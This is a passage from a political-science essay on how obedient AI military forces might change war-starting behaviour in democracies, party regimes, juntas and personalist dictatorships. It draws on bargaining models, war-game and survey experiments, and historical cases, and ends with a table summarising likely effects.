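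This result depends on the two sides agreeing about the odds, and they may well disagree when the weapons have never been used in battle. Suppose the ruler believes that his new forces give him an 80 percent chance of winning, while the neighbour thinks they are mostly for show and still puts his odds at 50 percent. The ruler will accept nothing below 70 and the neighbour will offer no more than 60, so they cannot reach a deal. Such a disagreement rules out any settlement once it exceeds the combined cost of the war, which is 20 points here, or 12 if the ruler personally bears a cost of only 2. Weeks similarly writes in her reply to the reviewers that inaccurate views about the likelihood of winning shrink the range of possible bargains.

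AI forces seem likely to produce such disagreements. A neighbour can count tanks by satellite but can't see how good their software is. A demonstration might be rigged, and an honest one could teach the neighbour how to defeat the system. The ruler might not know how well the system would work either, for the reasons that worried Parnas and because his officials might be afraid to report failed tests. Uncertainty does not always lead to war, however. If the ruler doubted his machines while the neighbour feared them, there would be more room for a deal than if both knew the truth.

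Machines are also poor signals of a ruler's resolve. A secure dictator can make his threats more believable by mobilising an army at great expense, but sending robots to the border puts none of his people at risk. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* argues that automated weapons don't show the other side how much their owner is willing to suffer. To find out, an opponent may attack civilians, prolong the war or spread it to places where the machines can't fight. By this reasoning, AI forces could win their battles quickly and still leave the ruler in a long war.

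The danger also rises if one side expects the balance of power to shift. Suppose the odds are even today, but in two years the ruler's AI forces will raise his chance of winning to 80 percent. If the neighbour fights now, it can expect 40 percent of what is in dispute, after subtracting its losses from the war. If it waits, it can get at most 30, because the ruler will then accept nothing below 70. Unless he can compensate the neighbour in advance, it does better to attack at once. Both would gain from a lasting promise to keep the present division, but nobody could make him keep it. The shift has this effect only if it is larger than the two sides' combined losses from fighting, so slow improvement matters less than a sudden jump that the neighbour can see coming.

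In 1914 some German generals argued for fighting Russia before it completed its rearmament, which they expected in about 1917. A ruler's neighbours could see the same reason to attack before his AI forces are ready. If the ruler had such forces first and expected his neighbours to catch up, he could also see a reason to attack before they did.

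## Would elected and party leaders with obedient AI act like personalist rulers?

Party leaders would be the most likely to act like personalist rulers if AI forces obeyed them personally and they used that security to take over appointments. Elected leaders would probably remain more cautious as long as voters could remove them, though they might use force more often on a small scale because they would be risking machines instead of soldiers. Junta leaders already start about as many disputes as personalist rulers, so it is hard to say whether they would start more or fewer. Existing personalist rulers would mainly become harder to overthrow.

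### What an elected leader would still face

Obedient AI doesn't abolish elections, courts, legislatures or newspapers. If a president used AI forces to stay in office after losing an election, he would be a dictator, and the evidence about personalist dictators would apply to him. It applies less clearly to a president who would leave if he lost, because other people could still punish him.

Some elected leaders need not worry about losing the next election because their constitutions forbid them to run again. Paola Conconi, Nicolas Sahuguet and Maurizio Zanardi studied them in *Democratic Peace and Electoral Accountability* (2014), using data on conflicts between states from 1816 to 2001. They found that pairs of democracies were less likely to fight than other pairs, but that this did not hold for democracies whose leaders faced binding term limits. In those countries, the pattern of disputes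 also depended on whether the leader was in his last term. Because voters chose the leaders in both last and earlier terms, this is some of the best evidence that fear of losing office restrains elected leaders. A last-term president is still heavily constrained, though, because his party wants to win the next election and he needs officials and a legislature to get anything done.

AI could weaken the check that advisers place on elected leaders. In April 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane and killed all 31 people on board. President Nixon considered bombing a North Korean airfield, but his secretaries of defence and state argued against it, and he sent a naval force instead. A president with an AI staff could have a strike planned without asking anyone who might object.

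Legislatures find it harder to assert themselves when none of their country's soldiers are dying. American law requires a president to end "hostilities" within 60 days, or 90 in some circumstances, unless Congress authorises them. In 2011 the Obama administration kept bombing Libya past that limit. It argued that the operation did not amount to hostilities, partly because there were no American ground troops, no American casualties and little risk of casualties. A president with robot soldiers could make a similar argument about a much larger war.

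Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that with fewer people on the battlefield, journalists and civilian overseers would also find it harder to learn what happened there. Voters would then be less likely to hear about failures and punish leaders for them.

### Do voters back wars fought by machines?

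Simmons-Edler and colleagues also argue, without offering new data, that machines make it easier to win public support at home for aggressive war, because fewer of the attacker's own soldiers die. Researchers have tested a version of this argument with drones, which already keep pilots out of danger.

Walsh and Schulzke (2015), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, recruited more than 3,000 Americans online. Each person read one of twelve invented news stories about a planned American attack in Yemen and rated their support for the attack on a four-point scale. The stories varied the means of attack (drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops) and its purpose (to kill terrorists, stop mass killings, punish a threat to oil shipments or save a government from its internal opponents). About 300 people read each story.

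People preferred drones to ground troops whatever the purpose of the attack, and to piloted aircraft for every purpose except stopping mass killings. But the differences were small. The gap in support between drones and ground troops was about as large as the gap between men and women. The purpose also mattered, and support was highest for killing terrorists. Walsh and Schulzke conclude that drones could create a majority for war when the public is almost evenly divided but would not make an unpopular war popular.

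Even this small effect may be an overestimate. Leaders may choose drones where ground troops would be in particular danger, so people who read that the president has chosen drones may also draw conclusions about the war itself. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, ran three further experiments in which they led people to believe that the weather had determined the choice. Support for the attack was then no different whether it used drones or ground troops.

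Europeans also seem to slightly prefer drones. In a survey of 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany about an attack on al-Qaeda, average support was 4.00 out of 7 for drones and 3.77 for paratroopers. Telling people that drones would put none of their own soldiers at risk made them expect fewer deaths but hardly raised support. Most such experiments use American participants and often describe terrorist targets, which *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* warns may inflate approval. Few participants were probably thinking about an invasion of a neighbouring country.

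These experiments also measure support for a war before it begins, while casualties may matter more as a war goes on. The political scientist John Mueller found that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 percentage points each time American casualties grew tenfold. At that rate, an army of machines that kept casualties at 100 instead of 10,000 would keep support about 30 points higher, though this is a crude extrapolation, since people also tire of wars for other reasons.

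Walsh and Schulzke point out that greater autonomy could not make drone pilots any safer, because they are already far from the fighting, but this applies only to air strikes. The United States lost about 140 service members in the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and more than 4,000 in the occupation that followed. Robots that could patrol a city would prevent most of the deaths in such an occupation, which drones cannot do. Voters re-elected George W. Bush in 2004 and took Congress away from his party in 2006, when the war had become much bloodier. If robots had done the patrolling, his party might have kept Congress.

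However, Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect weaker countries that can't kill enemy soldiers to turn to terrorism and attacks on civilians. Such attacks would again expose voters to the harms of war.

### Who pays for the machines?

Jonathan Caverley's *Democratic Militarism* (2014) argues that voters can favour aggressive policies because the burden falls on other people. A country can fight with many soldiers or with expensive equipment. Soldiers come from ordinary families, but taxes pay for equipment, and richer people pay more tax. The more a military relies on equipment, the less of a war's burden falls on the typical voter, and the more war that voter should be willing to support.

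Suppose, with invented numbers, that a war would bring every household a benefit of 80 and cost an average of 100 per household, so the country as a whole should stay out of it. A typical household earns less than the average because a few rich households pull the average up. If its income is 70 percent of the average and the war is funded by taxes proportional to income, it pays 70 and comes out 10 ahead. If the government used conscripts instead and the burden fell equally on every household, the typical household would lose 20.

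Caverley supports the argument with opinion surveys and the histories of Britain, the United States and Israel. He suggests that American voters tolerated a firepower-heavy strategy in Vietnam, though it was badly suited to fighting guerrillas, because the alternative needed more infantry. Other things changed as armies bought more equipment, so the link is hard to isolate. Expensive weapons can also take money from things voters want, such as hospitals.

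An AI army would be an extreme case of what Caverley describes, since almost all of its cost would be equipment. If the government paid for it by borrowing or by taxing a few AI companies, the typical voter's share would shrink further. As the bargaining examples showed, a leader who feels only part of a war's cost demands more from his rival. Caverley's voters are in the same position, so a president who served them faithfully would have the same bias without escaping anyone's control.

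### When the lost aircraft has no crew

Machines could also make a crisis less likely to escalate. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran seven war games in which 28 people with military experience played American military planners in teams of three to five. In the scenario, a hostile state had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. Four teams learned that it was a drone, and three learned that it was a crewed plane and that all four people on board had died. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

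All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, the chance that all three would be in the crewed group was 1 in 35. The teams that lost drones proposed protests, sanctions, fighter escorts or shows of force. They still worried about looking weak, but one agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator" (the type of drone in the game).

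Lin-Greenberg then put a similar scenario to 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited air strike. On average they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived.

Real incidents have followed the same pattern, with stronger retaliation when the aircraft shot down had people on board. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In 2019 Iran shot down an American drone worth $130 million, and the United States replied with a cyberattack. President Trump said it would have made a big difference if someone had been on board. The pattern has exceptions. For example, Nixon did not bomb North Korea in 1969 after it shot down an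 American reconnaissance plane and killed 31 Americans.

The planners in these games were not politicians, who might care more about public anger. Restraint may also invite further attacks. Lin-Greenberg reports another war game in which players were more prone to shoot down a rival's drones because they did not expect much retaliation. In a Seed Daily article about his later book, he says that states are willing to use drones in disputes and less likely to retaliate when they lose them. This could lead to more incidents, each less likely to become a war. Most research on dictators counts threats and minor uses of force, so an elected leader with AI forces might look more like a personalist ruler in those statistics without fighting more wars.

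The war games tested only how a country reacts to losing its own machines. An invasion by robots would still kill the people who resisted it, and their government would have the usual reasons to escalate.

### Voters who want a fight

Elected leaders can also start disputes because voters hold them to account. Joo, Bolte and colleagues studied populist leaders worldwide from 1886 to 2014 in *Right-Wing Populist Leaders, Nationalist Rhetoric, and Dispute Initiation in International Politics* (2025). Right-wing populists were more likely than other leaders to start militarised disputes, but only in participatory democracies, where civil society groups are active in politics.

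Bolte attributes the result to the leaders' promises. Right-wing populists tell voters that foreigners have humiliated the nation and that it must take revenge. A dictator can say this to look strong and then do nothing, because few people can make him keep his word. In a participatory democracy, the same speeches energise groups that keep pressing the leader to act and may vote against him if he doesn't. In survey experiments in India and Japan, such rhetoric increased confidence in the leader among voters of all political leanings.

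The result fits the idea of audience costs, and on its own it suggests that a leader whom voters could no longer punish might start fewer disputes. But populists may also win elections where relations with a neighbour are already getting worse, in which case the tension could explain both their election and the dispute.

*Do populists escalate international disputes?* (2024) compares how populist governments and their predecessors handled six disputes, two each in Bolivia, India and the Philippines, using 71 expert interviews. Populists escalated a dispute when they used it heavily to mobilise supporters at home and made the decisions about it themselves. Obedient AI would make the second condition easier to meet, because a leader could run a dispute without his foreign ministry. Six disputes are too few to show how often the two conditions produce escalation.

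These findings, together with those on casualties, suggest a danger that doesn't require the leader to escape his voters at all. AI could make voters care less about losing a war while they resented backing down as much as ever. In the earlier bargaining example, two countries with equal chances of winning dispute a prize worth 100, and the rival will concede up to 60 to avoid a war. Suppose war costs the leader's country 10, and he feels all of it. Voters would punish him by 15 for settling and by 20 for a defeat, which has an even chance of happening. The lowest share he will accept is

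50 − 10 + 15 − 20/2 = 45,

so there is plenty of room for a deal. Now suppose machines cut the cost of the war to 4 and the punishment for defeat to 5, because few families have lost anyone. His minimum rises to

50 − 4 + 15 − 5/2 = 58.5,

and only deals between 58.5 and 60 remain. The numbers are invented, but he has become much harder to satisfy although voters can still remove him.

### Could a party leader escape his party?

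Party regimes could lose the most restraint if their leaders had obedient AI. If fear of colleagues fully explained why bosses start more disputes than party leaders in Weeks's main estimates, a party leader's odds of starting a dispute would triple once he no longer had to fear his colleagues. The true effect is probably smaller, because parties also tend to promote cautious people.

China is the most important case, because its ruling party commands a large nuclear-armed military and has the industry to automate it. Weeks treats China as personalist under Mao and as a party regime afterwards. Under Mao, China entered the Korean War in 1950, attacked India in 1962 and ambushed Soviet border troops in 1969. It invaded Vietnam in 1979, three years after Mao's death. It has not fought a war since, although its navy killed 64 Vietnamese in a clash over a reef in 1988. This record fits Weeks's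 theory only loosely, because China invaded Vietnam under the more constrained kind of government.

The standard classifications end before Xi Jinping became party leader in November 2012. Weeks's data on disputes stop in 1999, and the regime data by Geddes, Wright and Frantz stop in 2010. Susan Shirk, a political scientist who specialises in China, judged in *China in Xi's "New Era"* (2018) that personalistic rule was returning. That year the legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency, and in 2022 Xi began a third term as party leader.

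Weeks's eight questions can be applied to Xi's China, though the answers here are rough judgements. By 2022 Xi had filled the party's top committee with allies, so a researcher could reasonably answer yes to the questions about who gets high office, who chooses the politburo and whether it is a rubber stamp. He also chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. That makes four yes answers, one short of the threshold. He has not named a relative as his heir, and it is hard to know how far he listens to his officers. The other two answers depend on interpretation. Xi has reorganised the military and removed many senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission, whom the party expelled in October 2025, officially for corruption. If a researcher decided that some of these officers were dissenters, China would have five yes answers and count as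 a personalist regime.

China's conduct under Xi doesn't settle whether party leaders with more personal power act like personalist rulers. Chinese troops killed 20 Indian soldiers in a 2020 clash fought with clubs and stones, and China has held large exercises around Taiwan and used water cannon on Philippine ships, but it has not started a war. Its navy also grew greatly in the same years, so Xi's greater personal power is only one possible reason for China's assertiveness.

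In China, AI forces could put one man in control just by following the rules, even if they had no personal loyalty to him. Since 2017, the party's constitution has given the chairman of the Central Military Commission overall responsibility for the commission. The chairman is not always the party leader. Jiang Zemin gave up the party leadership in 2002 but remained chairman until 2004, so for two years such forces would have obeyed him rather than his successor, Hu Jintao.

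The party's best chance to prevent this would come before the forces existed. Senior figures who understood the danger could insist that several of them approve any large operation, or divide control of the systems between agencies. Stalin's successors acted on a similar fear in June 1953, three months after his death, when they arrested Lavrentiy Beria, partly because they were afraid he would use the security police, which he controlled, against them. But they needed the army's help, and Beria had not yet become leader. Elites who owe their posts to a leader already in charge would find it much harder to object.

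The larger change in conduct might come with the next leader. A party leader who has just acquired AI forces was still screened by colleagues who judged him safe. If those forces let him choose his successor alone, the party would lose its power to screen leaders as well as its power to punish them. The next leader might be a son or a favourite, and nobody could correct the choice.

### Juntas and their hawks

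Obedient AI would remove the influence of officers who can restrain a junta's leader and of officers who push him to fight. Weeks's data don't show which effect would be larger. Strongmen start somewhat more disputes than juntas in her main model, but somewhat fewer when she compares each pair of states with itself over time. If obedient AI turned a junta into one-man military rule, her estimates would therefore allow for either a modest increase or a modest decrease in how often it starts disputes.

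Argentina's junta felt pressure from hawkish officers in two crises. In December 1978 it came within hours of attacking Chile over islands in the Beagle Channel. Hardline generals wanted war, and President Jorge Videla depended on them too much to ignore them. The junta called off the attack and accepted mediation by the Pope. In 1982 Admiral Jorge Anaya, the head of the navy, was the strongest advocate of taking the Falklands, and Galtieri needed his support to hold the presidency. If they had had forces of their own, Videla could have settled with Chile sooner and Galtieri would not have needed Anaya's support. It is less clear whether Galtieri would have left the Falklands alone, because he also hoped that the invasion would make him popular and, as an officer himself, may have shared Anaya's view of force.

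### Rulers who are already unchecked

Obedient AI would change decision-making least among personalist rulers, since few people can stop or punish them now. It would mostly protect them from coups, which could lead to more disputes even if their behaviour stayed the same. A ruler who starts one dispute every ten years will start two if AI keeps him in power for twenty years instead of ten. But the total number of disputes rises only if his replacement would have started fewer.

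These rulers still have to consider, to some extent, how war affects their people. When Putin called up reservists in September 2022, hundreds of thousands of Russians left the country. For at least the next three years he relied mainly on volunteers, whom the state paid large bonuses. Replacing soldiers with robots would let him avoid both the bonuses and the unrest. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* uses a game-theoretic model of major powers confronting each other over a third country. It concludes that autonomous weapons could make war somewhat more likely by improving the chances of success, lowering its economic cost or increasing its political benefits, though none of these effects is certain. But it also found that robotic weapons made no significant difference to Russian public support for a military intervention in one scenario. A personalist ruler might therefore gain more from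 not having to recruit soldiers than from any increase in popularity.

### The four kinds of regime compared

The table shows how obedient AI would probably affect each of the four channels through which regime type might influence war. The rating in brackets shows how strong the evidence is that such a change would alter a leader's conduct. "Moderate" means studies of real conflicts support the link, "mixed" means the studies disagree, and "weak" means the support comes only from a few cases, simulations or reasoning. None of the evidence comes from leaders who have had obedient AI.

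| Regime | Punishment after the fact | Selection of leaders | Information | Cost of war to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | Little change while voters can remove the leader (moderate) | Little change while voters choose (weak) | Better or worse, depending on the adviser he picks (weak) | Falls, as fewer voters lose relatives (mixed) |
| Party regime | Falls sharply if the forces obey him personally (moderate) | Changes once he can pick his own successor (weak) | Better or worse, but experienced colleagues lose influence (weak) | Falls, as he needs fewer soldiers (weak) |
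| Junta | Falls, but hawkish officers lose influence too (mixed) | Changes once he can pick his own successor (weak) | Better or worse, depending on the adviser he picks (weak) | Falls, as he needs fewer soldiers (weak) |
| Existing personalist ruler | Already slight, and falls a little further (mixed) | No change until he dies or falls (weak) | Better if he wants the truth (weak) | Falls, as he can avoid unpopular call-ups (weak) |
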